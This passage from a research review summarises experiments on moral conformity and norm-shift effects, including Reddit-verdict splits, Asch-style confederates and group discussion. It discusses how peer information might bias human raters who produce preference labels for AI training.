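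In a third experiment, with 143 people, Fedorov first collected a control group's answers to 27 dilemmas. The other group then saw a majority opposed to the control group's usual answer on 18 of them. Majorities in either direction roughly doubled the odds that a participant would give more answers of the kind they favored. On the remaining nine dilemmas, where the displayed splits were close to even, the groups did not differ detectably. This fits the formula in the previous section.

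But the effect was significant in only 11 of the 18 dilemmas when each was tested separately. Women responded less than men to consequentialist majorities, but only in dilemmas about what a third person should do.

A smaller Russian study found another kind of asymmetry. Badiev (2025), in *Personality factors of moral conformity in solving moral dilemmas*, had 66 students answer dilemmas alongside pie charts that reversed the real majority. Some students conformed to each kind of majority. Others moved away from the majority they saw, but only when it was deontological, which would make their λ negative. The study split its few participants across two experimental and two control groups, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

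The asymmetry between kinds of majority therefore seems to depend on the dilemmas, the sample and the design. Conformity is more robust, since it appeared in at least one direction in all of these experiments. Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter (2023), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, preregistered a follow-up that shows each participant different kinds of majority, partly to test whether the majorities' consistency matters. A developer trying to measure λ would have a similar problem, because a value estimated from one set of questions and one kind of majority might not apply to others.

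### Everyday dilemmas, before and after

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used more ordinary problems and a much larger sample. Their dilemmas come from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and other users say whether the poster was at fault. One poster, for example, was a millionaire and had not told their partner. Chatbot users are more likely to ask about conflicts like these than about whether to throw someone off a lifeboat.

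The researchers selected 135 posts on 32 topics, such as money, family and work, with 54,827 verdicts in total. They reduced each verdict to whether or not the poster was at fault. They deliberately included many divisive posts. In 105 of the 135, the less popular verdict had between 30% and 50% of the votes.

The participants were 2,159 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judged two dilemmas, for 4,318 responses in total. For each dilemma, they read the post, gave a verdict, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. After an intermediate step, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating again.

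The intermediate step depended on which of four arms the participant was in, and the researchers assigned the arms at random:

- In the control arm, participants chose a topic label for the dilemma and learned nothing about other people's views.
- In the split arm, they saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed and disagreed with their verdict.
- In the certainty arm, they saw what percentage of users on each side sounded certain, but not how many users were on each side. A language model had classified the comments as certain or not.
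- In the combined arm, they saw both the split and the certainty figures.

The figures were real and came with a picture of 100 small human icons. Participants saw no arguments from either side.

Chen and colleagues call a response weakened if the participant changed their verdict or kept it with less confidence, and strengthened if they kept it with more confidence. Weakening was more common in the split arm (15.9%) than in the control arm (5.3%). Strengthening was also more common in the split arm, at 25.9% compared with 8.6% of the responses that had not started at maximum confidence.

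A binary preference label records a rater's choice but not her confidence, so it would miss most of these changes. The table therefore separates changed verdicts from drops in confidence.

| Outcome | Control | Split | Certainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, of all responses | 5.3% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Changed verdict, of all responses | 3.2% | 8.9% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Less confident, of those who kept their verdict | 2.2% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
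| Strengthened, of those below maximum confidence | 8.6% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 20.9% |

In the split arm, 95 of 1,072 responses (8.9%) changed verdict, 75 kept the verdict with less confidence, and 126 kept it with more. Binary labels would record only the 95 changed verdicts, about a third of the responses that changed in verdict or confidence. In the control arm, 3.2% changed verdict simply because they were asked twice, so seeing the split accounts for about 5.7 changed verdicts per 100 responses.

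The other two-thirds would show up in ratings of how strongly raters prefer an answer, but would disappear if the developer reduced those ratings to wins and losses. This would hide evidence that peer information was affecting raters, even though it may seem like a benefit.

### Minorities, majorities and the effect on a vote

The effect depended strongly on whether participants were in the minority. In the split arm, 27.3% of responses weakened when most Reddit users disagreed with the participant, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. These figures include drops in confidence. In a separate statistical model of changed verdicts alone, the odds that a participant switched were about 2.4 times higher when 60% of Reddit users disagreed with them than when 40% did.

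This comparison is less reliable than the one between arms. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the split, but participants put themselves in the minority or the majority with their first verdict. People who started in the minority may have misread the post more often, or may have been less sure of their view. The invented percentages in the trolley experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided which side had the majority.

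The model of changed verdicts gives a very rough estimate of λ. Suppose that participants start out divided 60–40 on a dilemma, and that Reddit users are divided the same way. At the rates the model implies, about 6% of the majority and 13% of the minority would switch after seeing the split, making the vote about 62–38. In the control arm, where about 3% switch overall, the vote would become about 59–41. In the formula from the previous section, a difference of this size corresponds to a λ of about 0.25. A dilemma with an 80–20 split gives nearly the same value.

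Chen and colleagues don't calculate λ, and this estimate assumes the two sides don't differ in other ways, such as initial confidence. If the estimate is roughly right, the earlier examples with λ = 0.5 overstated the effect of a single display. A pool that privately splits 55–45 but believes 80% of colleagues choose A would give A about 63% of its labels, rather than 71%. The reward gap would still rise from 0.20 to about 0.55.

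The estimate also shows why the share of changed verdicts is a poor measure of the effect on a dataset. Some participants leave the majority while others join it, so the changes partly cancel out. In the 60–40 example, almost 9% of people switch, but the display moves the vote by less than three points.

### Confidence on each side

Information about others' certainty affected people's responses even when they couldn't tell which side had more people. In the certainty arm, 18.5% of responses weakened when the participant's own side sounded less certain than the other, compared with 5.3% when it sounded equally or more certain.

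When participants saw the split as well as the certainty figures, the opposing side's certainty no longer had a clear effect, but their own side's certainty still did. With the split alone, 27.3% of minority responses weakened, compared with 18.1% in the combined arm when minority participants could also see that their side was at least as certain as the majority. Adding the certainty figures did not increase the split's influence, and participants changed their verdicts less often in the combined arm (5.2%) than in the split arm (8.9%). So showing raters more about each other will not necessarily influence them more.

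Chen and colleagues call this pattern double-edged. Confident allies may help a minority hold on to a view that is right, but may also keep it from correcting a mistake. The experiment can't show which happened, because the dilemmas have no established right answers. Similarly, a developer who saw labels move toward the majority would not know from that alone whether the labels had improved.

Participants also gave 2,744 usable explanations of their answers. Some treated the split as a reason for doubt, including one who wrote that seeing the audience divided almost evenly "leaves me a little uncertain either way". Another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." When participants mentioned a displayed figure, they accepted it as relevant in 60% to 81% of explanations, depending on the figure and the arm. This fits informational influence, but people who went along to fit in might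 not say so, and the explanations were optional. Chen and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate conformity from other processes such as selective attention.

### Who changes their mind

Participants who were initially most confident had about 85% lower odds of changing their verdict than those who were least confident. This supports the idea that beliefs about peers mainly change the labels of raters who were close to indifferent. The seriousness of the dilemma had no consistent relationship with how often people changed their verdicts.

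It is less clear whether some kinds of people are generally more susceptible. In a later experiment, Fedorov (2025) classed 34% of participants as clearly conforming to at least one kind of majority, but found no link between conformity and personality traits. Badiev found no link either. Chen and colleagues, who had many more participants, found that people who describe themselves as spontaneous decision-makers changed their verdicts more often. The odds of changing a verdict were about 1.5 times as high for men as for women, and about 3.3 times as high for South Africans as for Australians.

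The national comparison was exploratory and doesn't explain the difference, which could come from how familiar people in each country are with Reddit, the situations in the posts, or paid surveys. If raters in different countries also differ this much, moving an annotation project from one country to another could change how much peer information affects the labels, even if people in both countries would give the same answers on their own.

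### How far this applies to raters

Chen and colleagues assigned participants to arms at random and asked everyone to judge twice, so the difference between the split arm and the control arm is good evidence that seeing how others judged changed people's moral verdicts, without any argument or social contact. However, participants who see a chart and then the same question again may guess that the researchers expect a reaction. The control arm accounts for the effect of being asked twice, but not for this guess.

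The experiment measured only immediate responses, so it can't show whether the changes last. This may not matter much for a single preference label, which records what the rater thinks when she clicks, but it matters more for the rest of her work. If seeing one result changes how she judges the next hundred comparisons, hiding later results won't prevent that. If the effect wears off within minutes, it distorts only the items on which she saw a result.

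Like raters, the participants were paid. Chen and colleagues gave them £1.95 for a task that typically took 14 minutes, and some raters find work through similar websites. But the participants judged whether a person in a story was at fault, whereas raters judge which of two chatbot answers is better, often with pages of instructions that may determine the choice. The participants also learned how anonymous Reddit users had judged, and could disagree with them without consequences. A rater who sees her own colleagues' choices, on a platform that may check how often she agrees with them, has stronger reasons to follow them. Clear instructions would tend to make λ smaller than in the experiment, and screening for agreement would tend to make it larger, so the experiment's estimate could be too high or too low for raters.

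The rater in the nursing-exam example suspected how her colleagues had voted but never saw their votes. Participants in the control arm could also guess what other people would think of the dilemma, and their guesses may have affected their first verdicts. The comparison between arms therefore measures the effect of new information about others, not the effect of beliefs participants already held. Someone who had correctly guessed the split might not have changed their verdict on seeing it, even if that guess had shaped their first answer.

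## Experiments that change beliefs about what is common or approved

The rater in the nursing-exam example might know nothing about her colleagues' votes but have heard that most nursing students cheat at some point. She would then know that cheating is common, but not whether people think it is acceptable. In norm-shift experiments, psychologists change what participants believe is common or approved and measure how the participants' judgments change.

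Common behavior usually seems acceptable, so we might expect people to judge a behavior more acceptable when they believe it is more common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common people consider a behavior and how appropriate they consider it, across 150 behaviors, each in a particular situation. People may avoid doing what others disapprove of, or they may infer that a behavior is acceptable because it is common, which psychologists call the "common is moral" hypothesis. Unlike the correlation, an experiment that changes only how common a behavior appears can distinguish between these explanations.

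### Own views and other people's views

In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (2024), Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran six such studies with 2,671 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They cite earlier experiments in which people rated both selfish and generous behavior as more moral when it was common. Their own studies added a distinction between first-order judgments and second-order beliefs, and measured both before and after people learned how common a behavior was.

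In the five main studies, participants first read short scenarios, such as one about cheating on a test. Using sliders from 0 to 100, they rated how moral they thought the behavior was, how moral they thought other people considered it, how much others would approve, and how likely they would be to do it themselves. Then they answered ten trivia questions, which Deutchman and colleagues included to disguise the study's purpose. Finally, they read the same scenarios with the number of people doing the behavior added, and rated everything again. One randomly chosen group read that 20% of the people in the scenario were doing it (1 of 5, 2 of 10 or 4 of 20), and the other group read that 80% were. The sixth study, a pilot, had no first round of ratings.

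Besides fairness, the scenarios covered harm (stealing a coworker's lunch), convention (talking in a library) and personal preference (wearing socks with sandals). The combined analysis includes only behaviors that people view negatively, because ratings of positive behaviors started near the top of the scale.

In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the average change in standard deviations (d). An asterisk marks a change not distinguishable from zero. The last column shows how much more the ratings rose in the 80% group than in the 20% group, as a range across the five studies.

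| Rating | Change after "80% do it" | Change after "20% do it" | Gap between groups, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far others approve | +0.81 | −0.16 | 24 to 30 |
| How moral others consider it | +0.47 | −0.11* | 15 to 21 |
| How moral the participant considers it | +0.007* | −0.08 | 1 to 6 |
| How likely the participant is to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 | 4 to 9 |

When participants learned that a behavior was common, they concluded that others considered it more moral, but their own judgment hardly changed. Before they saw the numbers, their own moral ratings and the ratings they expected from others had a correlation of 0.90, which alone might have suggested that the two were nearly interchangeable.

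However, the 0.007 probably understates the effect of the information. Participants' own ratings of harm and preference behaviors fell slightly in both groups, even when they learned that 80% of people did these things. Perhaps people judge a bad act a little more harshly the second time they read about it, or perhaps learning that most people do it reminds them why they object. Deutchman and colleagues had no group that rated everything twice without seeing a number, so they can't tell how much ratings would have changed without the information.

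Comparing the two groups avoids most of this problem, because both rated everything twice. Participants' own moral judgments differed between the groups by 6.2, 2.7, 2.4, 1.4 and 2.1 points in the five studies, and all five differences were statistically significant. Their beliefs about others' moral judgments differed by 18.7, 15.5, 16.0, 16.3 and 21.0 points. So people's own views moved, but in four of the five studies they moved less than a fifth as much as their beliefs about others.

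Learning that a behavior was uncommon had small effects throughout. One likely reason is that participants already expected behaviors such as stealing lunches to be uncommon, and they tended to change their ratings more when the number conflicted with what they had believed before. This tendency also suggests that they weren't just copying the number 80 or 20 onto the slider.

Deutchman and colleagues interpret the contrast as a self-other asymmetry, in which people overestimate how easily others' moral views are swayed. But participants may have just inferred what the people in the scenario believed from what they did. If 16 of 20 people cheat on a test, most of them probably don't consider it very wrong, whether or not they influenced each other. Participants could draw that conclusion and still see no reason to change their own minds.

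A rater who has just learned that most nursing students cheat might barely change her answer if she is instructed to say whether cheating is wrong, but change it a good deal if she is instructed to say whether most people would find it wrong.

### Social norms and moral norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a reason why this kind of information might not easily change people's own judgments. On her account, people follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it and think others expect them to. Someone who tips waiters for these reasons might stop in a country where nobody tips. She holds that people internalize moral norms, however, and follow them whatever others do or expect. Personal preferences don't depend on others' expectations either, but people don't internalize them as rules.

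If this is right, information about frequency should matter for fairness and convention, which Deutchman and colleagues expected to be conditional, and much less for harm and preferences. Their results partly support this. The gap between the 80% and 20% groups in participants' own moral judgments was 3.3 points larger for fairness than for harm, and 6.3 points larger for convention than for harm. These differences are big, given that the average gaps were only 1 to 6 points. They may also explain why the first study, which used only fairness and convention, had the largest gap.

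Beliefs about others' moral judgments, however, changed about as much for harm as for fairness, with a difference of only 0.25 points. Participants also said they would be slightly more likely to do harmful things after learning that these were common, though this effect was much smaller than for fairness or convention. Deutchman and colleagues conclude that Bicchieri's theory has some support, but that even moral norms may be somewhat sensitive to what others do.

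The result for beliefs about others seems to be weak evidence against Bicchieri's theory, which is about what a person's compliance depends on. Someone can learn that most of her coworkers see nothing wrong with stealing lunches, which changes her second-order belief, and still refuse to steal one because her own norm is unconditional. The better test is whether people's own judgments and intentions change, and on those measures harm was the most resistant category or close to it. The evidence therefore supports the distinction fairly well as a difference of degree, but not as a sharp boundary.

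For preference data, this suggests that a rater's susceptibility (λ) varies by topic. Information about peers should influence raters more when a comparison is about etiquette or a fair division of chores than when it is about whether someone gets hurt. The nursing-exam case involves both fairness and harm, because cheating is unfair and the argument for reporting it is that patients could be harmed. Two raters who focus on different issues in this case could respond differently to the same information about their peers.

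### Following opponents and meaningless numbers

A rater might also care whose behavior she is learning about. According to self-categorization theory, people adopt the norms of groups they identify with and avoid the norms of groups they don't. *Conformity to the descriptive norms of people with opposing political or social beliefs* (Pryor, Perfors and Howe, 2019) tested this with a dilemma in which a man robs a bank and gives all the money to a run-down orphanage. Participants used a six-point scale of certainty to choose between calling the police and leaving him alone.

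In the first experiment, people picked the social issue they cared about most, such as gun control, and gave their opinion on it. They then read that about 60% of earlier participants who agreed with them had made a certain choice about the robber. Half also read that about 85% of those who disagreed with them had made the opposite choice. The second experiment used Democrats and Republicans as the two groups instead. After exclusions, the two experiments had 264 and 508 participants, all Americans.

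Participants followed their own side. The odds of an answer closer to leaving the robber alone were higher when 60% of their side had left him alone than when 60% had reported him, by a factor of about 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second. Learning that 85% of their opponents had done the opposite roughly canceled this effect, leaving odds ratios of about 1.1 and 0.85. If participants had wanted to distance themselves from their opponents, it should have strengthened the effect. The reduction appeared in both experiments but was statistically significant only in the second.

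Participants don't seem to have treated the groups as equals, however. If they had averaged 60% on one side with 85% on the other, they should have leaned clearly toward their opponents' choice, but they ended up close to neutral. In earlier experiments with equally strong majorities, the same researchers had found that people conformed more to their own group. They conclude that people conform to both kinds of group, but more to their own. Neither American party is known for a view about robbers who donate to orphanages, so this experiment didn't cover cases where a group's reputation could matter. A rater may react quite differently to a majority whose position she already considers typical of her opponents.

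These results also give a rough value of λ. Under the formula used earlier for a rater's choice, the difference between a 60% majority for one option and a 60% majority for the other implies a λ of about 1.1 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 0.4 to 1.9 and 0.2 to 1.3, but both are well above the 0.25 or so implied by the experiment with Reddit verdicts. Participants in that experiment had already given a verdict before they saw the figures, while participants here answered only once, after seeing them. A rater may be more influenced by a tally she sees before judging than by one she sees afterward, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

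The earlier work by Pryor and colleagues is harder to explain with any formula based on beliefs about others. They told participants about norms that were arbitrary and didn't reflect anyone's preferences. Participants understood this but still conformed, and they conformed more when they identified with the group. Neither of the usual reasons for conforming applies, because an arbitrary number is no evidence about which choice is right, and nobody would disapprove of a participant for ignoring it. Pryor and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, such as people drifting toward any number or option they have just seen.

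If raters behave in the same way, a displayed percentage may affect their labels even when they are told it is random or out of date. In that case, λ can include the effect of a number that the rater doesn't believe. The answer would depend on the display, but it would not be a socially contingent judgment in the strict sense, because the display would not have changed the rater's beliefs about what others chose.

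### A vote that changes what seems appropriate

People can also learn from a collective decision what others approve of. In *Social Norms and Elections*, Apffelstaedt, Freundt and Oslislo (2021) asked whether a vote could make selfish behavior seem appropriate. They recruited 500 people on Prolific in five groups of 100. Each group had a raffle for £100, in which half the members received ten tickets each and the other half none. The moral question was whether someone with ten tickets should give three to someone without any.

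When there was no vote, 97% of participants rated giving as socially appropriate and 12% rated not giving as appropriate. Another group imagined that a majority of its members had voted for a nonbinding rule that everyone should keep their tickets, and 66% rated not giving as appropriate. When the same people imagined that the majority had voted for the opposite rule, 8% did.

Apffelstaedt and colleagues recruited the no-vote group two years after the others, which weakens the comparison with it. But the gap between 66% and 8% comes from the same 100 people, so a difference between samples can't explain it.

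Apffelstaedt and colleagues paid a £2 bonus to participants whose rating matched the most common one in their group. This is output agreement, a payment or screening rule that rewards people for giving the same answer as others. It gave participants a reason to report their best guess about everyone else's answer and leave out any personal disagreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a vote changes second-order beliefs, in line with the large shifts in Deutchman and colleagues' studies, but it provides little evidence about first-order judgments, meaning what participants themselves thought was right.

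Behavior did change, however, in a separate experiment by two of the same researchers. When there was no rule, 61% of 400 people chose to give. After an election, 31% gave if the rule was to keep the tickets, and 77% gave if the rule was to give. People may have acted on what they thought others approved of without changing their own view of what was right.

A vote for selfishness also made participants agree less about whether giving was appropriate. Without the vote, almost everyone rated giving as appropriate to some degree. After it, the ratings spread over the whole scale, and close to 40% of participants rated giving as inappropriate. Apffelstaedt and colleagues suggest two explanations. The vote may be surprising news about what other people value, or it may add a second standard, obedience to an elected rule, which some people weigh more heavily against generosity than others do.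 The rule had less influence when participants imagined that voters had been offered money to switch sides or that poorer voters had been excluded. This fits both explanations, since such a vote is worse evidence of people's values and also has less authority.

Similarly, when a team of raters agrees that cautious answers are better, a new member may learn both what her colleagues think and a rule to follow. She might then favor cautious answers because of the rule, whether or not she finds her colleagues' opinion convincing. If some raters give the rule more weight than others do, an agreement meant to make labels consistent could make them more varied.

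### A passing bias or a lasting change

None of these experiments shows whether peer information still influences people after they stop seeing it. In the formula, peer information could add a term, λ · logit(q), that disappears when the rater moves on to a comparison that doesn't include it. Or it could change u, the rater's private leaning, and so affect later labels as well.

Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, compared computational models of these two possibilities. In their decision-biasing model, social influence temporarily alters people's choices but not their underlying values. In their value-shaping model, information about others' judgments changes the values themselves. They report that decision biasing did not adequately explain the data, and that value shaping better accounted for the persistence of the change. They also suggest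 that people may adopt new strategies for making moral choices, as well as changing individual answers. If so, a rater who sees that her colleagues favor rules over consequences in one case could start applying rules in other cases. But Calcott and Cushman have published these results only as a short conference abstract, without sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't easily judge how decisive the comparison was.

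Some earlier evidence supports this. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021) had 68 people make moral decisions before and after watching those of a prosocial or an antisocial peer. Participants' preferences became more like the peer's. In the fitted model, participants gave more weight to the features of a choice that served the peer's goals, independently of any change in their initial inclination toward one option.

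In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about cheating. In a brain scanner, 32 people could lie about a die roll to earn more money, and at first they lied in 55% of trials. They then alternated between reporting their own rolls and predicting whether members of a group had lied. Their cheating rate rose to 70% with a dishonest group. With an honest group it was 60%, not reliably different from the starting rate.

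In the best-fitting of four models, people's values stayed the same and cheating gained appeal in proportion to how likely they thought others were to cheat, which is close to a λ · logit(q) term. Despite the word "valuation" in the title, this model is nearer to Calcott and Cushman's decision biasing than to their value shaping. However, 13 participants said afterward that their beliefs about the morality of cheating in the task had changed. The same model also fitted these participants' behavior best, so either the model did not capture a real change in their views or the change had little to do with their behavior.

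Benistant and colleagues didn't include a final round without a group, so they couldn't observe directly whether the extra cheating would persist. Their task also paid people to cheat. A dishonest group may make it easier to take the money without making cheating seem right, whereas a rater gains nothing from either answer to a moral question unless the company rewards agreement. The evidence slightly favors lasting change in moral judgments, but it comes from small samples and one brief abstract.

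### Why some judgments move and others don't

The shift in people's own judgments was near zero here, but it is larger when people see others' verdicts. In the Duke experiment on the family dog and the lifeboat, the groups that saw opposite counts ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, compared with about 0.09 in Deutchman and colleagues' combined analysis. Seeing how Reddit users had split also nearly tripled the share of people who changed their verdict.

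One possible reason participants' own views barely moved is that Deutchman and colleagues told them what others did rather than what others judged acceptable. People often do things they consider wrong, so knowing that 80% of students cheat is poor evidence that cheating is acceptable. Knowing that 80% of people judged it acceptable would be better evidence, at least for someone who trusts their judgment. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants did infer that others considered the behavior more moral, by 15 to 21 points. If beliefs about others' judgments were enough to change people's minds, a shift of that size should have had a clearer effect.

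The cases also differed in difficulty. Most people are sure that stealing a coworker's lunch is wrong, but many are torn about a robber who gives to orphans. Deutchman and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since judgments about harm moved least and judgments about convention moved most. The Reddit experiment fits it too, since the most confident participants rarely changed their verdicts.

Even on difficult questions, other people's choices don't always influence moral judgments. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, studied a question people disagree about, which is whether to divide money equally or in the way that creates the largest total. Participants made 36 choices about their own and another person's earnings, and some saw which option most earlier participants had chosen and how large the majority was. Seeing this information had no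 significant effect on how selfish or how polarized the choices were. The earlier choices were mostly selfish, so participants could have used them as an excuse to keep more money, but on the whole they didn't. Perhaps they saw the majority as evidence of greed rather than of moral opinion, in which case it does matter whether people are shown what others did or what others thought was right.

Design differences may also explain some of the contrast. Deutchman and colleagues described as few as five people in a scenario, while the Duke participants read about groups of 58 or 65 real people, and the same percentage tends to have more influence when it comes from a larger group. Deutchman and colleagues also asked for participants' own views and others' views side by side, which may have encouraged people to apply what they had learned only to the question about others. Raters usually get only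 one question, so anything they have learned can affect only that answer. Asking for ratings before and after the information is a less likely cause, because the Reddit experiment did this too and still found clear changes.

The difference between clear wrongs and hard cases has the most support of these explanations, because it also accounts for differences within single experiments. But none of these researchers varied difficulty and the type of information separately. An experimenter could do so by including both easy and hard cases and, for each case, telling some people that 80% of others had done the act and the rest that 80% had judged it acceptable.

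Peer information would tell most raters which verdicts their colleagues chose, so the experiments in the previous section are the closer comparison. The tiny shift in people's own judgments about theft or cheating is therefore no reason to expect contested labels to be safe from peer influence. Raters can still learn about other people's behavior from the prompts. For example, a user who asks whether to report a friend might add that half the class cheated on the same exam. This is peer information in the broad sense, and every rater who judges the item will read it, even if the company hides their colleagues' votes.

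## Public answers, group discussion and AI advice

Most participants in the experiments so far learned about other people's judgments from a number or a short comment, then answered on their own. Raters who work as a team can influence each other more directly, by announcing their answers in front of colleagues or by discussing difficult items in calibration meetings, where they try to agree on a standard. Some raters also see an AI model's suggestion before they choose.

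Psychologists call it compliance when the rater in the nursing-exam example says "A" in a meeting but still thinks B is better. If the meeting changes her private view, she will probably favor answers like A when she works alone.

### Answering after a unanimous group

Deutsch and Gerard borrowed their line-matching task from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which became the standard test of conformity. The other people in the room are confederates, who pose as participants but work for the experimenter. On some rounds, they all give the same wrong answer aloud, and the participant, who answers last or nearly last, must either agree with them or contradict them in public.

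In Asch's study, 123 men gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of these rounds. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at a Swiss university and found a rate of 33%. Participants in both studies resisted the group about two-thirds of the time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes many accounts of Asch's work for playing this down. In the Swiss study, when confederates gave opinions on political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, participants conformed 38% of the time.

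Paying participants for correct answers reduced errors about the lines from 33% to 25%. But in an earlier experiment with 90 people, which Franzen and Mader also review, a cash prize for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. People who want to be right but can't tell which answer is correct have a reason to follow the group. A contested moral comparison is more like the hard task, so a bonus for accuracy might make raters rely on each other more.

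Several conformity studies have used moral questions instead of the lines. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) reports that Kundu and Cummins found strong conformity on moral dilemmas, but with only 33 students. It also reports that Lisciandra and colleagues, with 97 students, found less conformity on moral norms than on social norms and norms of decency.

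Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, note that Lisciandra and colleagues found no conformity when participants read the confederates' answers on a screen and replied by computer, which is closer to a rater's usual work. But a study of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the Reddit experiment, where seeing the split changed about six verdicts per 100.

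Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues ran the Asch procedure over Zoom with 120 adults. They randomly assigned participants to answer moral dilemmas either alone with the experimenter or aloud after four confederates. On eight of the 12 dilemmas, the confederates unanimously gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. On most of the others, they disagreed with one another to avoid suspicion. No participant guessed that the study was about conformity.

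In all eight dilemmas, the confederates' answer was more common than in the control group, by about 14 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in four dilemmas. Participants moved about as much toward deontological answers as toward utilitarian ones (utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, favors the greatest total benefit). This is further evidence against the general asymmetry between deontological and utilitarian majorities that Bostyn had reported in his earlier work with Roets.

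The control group had no audience, so part of the difference could come from speaking in front of other people. But an audience alone would not explain why participants' answers moved toward the confederates' answers in both directions.

Three of the four significant shifts came from dilemmas where almost nobody in the control group accepted the act. No one who answered alone accepted killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% did after four confederates had accepted it. A shift away from zero is easier to detect than an equal shift near 50%, which partly explains the pattern. The pattern still contrasts with the experiments on common behavior, where judgments about clear wrongs barely changed. Perhaps some participants said yes without believing it because they didn't want to object alone. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues had no private answers to compare with the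 spoken ones, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a real change of view.

### A private answer first

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, collected private answers before testing conformity. At home, 103 Polish students read about 20 people, such as a teaching assistant who talks back to the teacher, and judged whether each was mainly good or bad. About two weeks later, they judged the same people aloud in a laboratory, after three confederates had answered. The confederates always gave the opposite of the participant's private answer, and participants switched to match them 43% of the time.

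This result is easier to interpret because participants first answered in private. In the Zoom experiment, a participant who agreed with the confederates may have held that view all along, so the researchers could only compare group averages. Here, every agreement with the confederates was a change from the participant's earlier answer, so the researchers could count changes for each person and question, even when some people moved from "good" to "bad" and others moved the opposite way.

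However, some answers would have changed over two weeks anyway, and Bocian and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without confederates. They argue that moral judgments are fairly stable, citing correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over six to eight days. But if the same correlations applied to evenly split two-option answers, 15% to 20% of the answers would differ the second time. The confederates' effect would then be roughly 23 to 28 percentage points, which is still large.

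The study's significance tests don't solve this problem. They test whether more participants changed their answers in one direction than in the other, but the confederates pushed different participants in different directions. On one question, about a cheerleader who boos her own team, 56 of 103 participants changed their answer, but the result was not significant because nearly equal numbers changed in each direction.

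Participants changed 32% of their answers about people who caused harm or distress and 52% of those about unfairness. This fits the earlier evidence that judgments about harm are harder to change. But they changed only 36% of their answers about breaches of ordinary social norms, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, whereas judgments about convention had changed most in Deutchman and colleagues' experiments.

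Nobody answered privately again after the group session, so the 43% could include both compliance and real changes of view. An experiment by Aramovich and colleagues, also in Capuano and Chekroun's review, did include a later private answer. It put 170 students in an online chat where the majority accepted torture. In the chat, 80% expressed less opposition to torture than they had beforehand. The majority still influenced the students' later private answers, but less strongly. Students with strong moral convictions about torture resisted the majority more in both settings.

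### Verdicts reached in discussion

Raters in a calibration meeting argue and usually have to settle on an answer, whereas confederates in an Asch experiment state a verdict without giving reasons. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) studied this kind of discussion in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*. They had participants judge dilemmas alone, then in small groups, then alone again.

In each dilemma, a character breaks a moral norm for a greater benefit. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but stays silent to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Participants rated the character's decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable), so a higher rating counted as more utilitarian.

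The design distinguished between three explanations. If people use groups to show off their principles, group ratings should be less utilitarian than private ones. If discussion improves people's reasoning in a utilitarian direction, group ratings should be more utilitarian, and the change should last when people answer alone again. If being in a group just makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a norm, group ratings should also be more utilitarian, but the change should disappear when people answer alone again.

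In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five rated 16 dilemmas. The groups discussed eight of the dilemmas, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each. The group ratings were more utilitarian than the first private ratings, but the difference disappeared when participants rated the dilemmas alone again. Keshmirian (2021) interprets this as compliance in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the paper.

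The second experiment, with 70 people on Zoom, had less clear results. The average rating was 3.87 at first, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in private afterward. Only the rise from 3.87 to 4.11 was statistically significant. The last average could mean that people returned fully to their original view or that part of the change lasted, so the evidence that the shift fades comes mainly from the first experiment.

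Keshmirian and colleagues favor the stress explanation. Participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage, as this explanation predicts. But they reported the least anxiety after the final private stage. If lower stress alone made judgments more utilitarian, their judgments in that stage would have been the most utilitarian. They weren't, so stress seems at most part of the explanation.

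An unchanged average also doesn't show that people kept their own views. Suppose four participants privately rate a dilemma 2, 3, 5 and 6, agree on a group rating of 4, and then each privately rate it 4. The average is 4 throughout, although every participant has changed their rating. This would be a serious change in a preference dataset, because the four ratings would now record the group's compromise instead of four different opinions.

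Two preregistered studies by Markus Germar suggest that something like this can happen. *Compromising on Moral Issues*, his 2025 conference abstract, describes the same sequence of private, group and private judgments, with ten dilemmas. He found evidence against a utilitarian shift. Groups compromised and moved toward the opinion that most of their members already held, and members' later private judgments changed too. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it can't outweigh the published experiments on its own.

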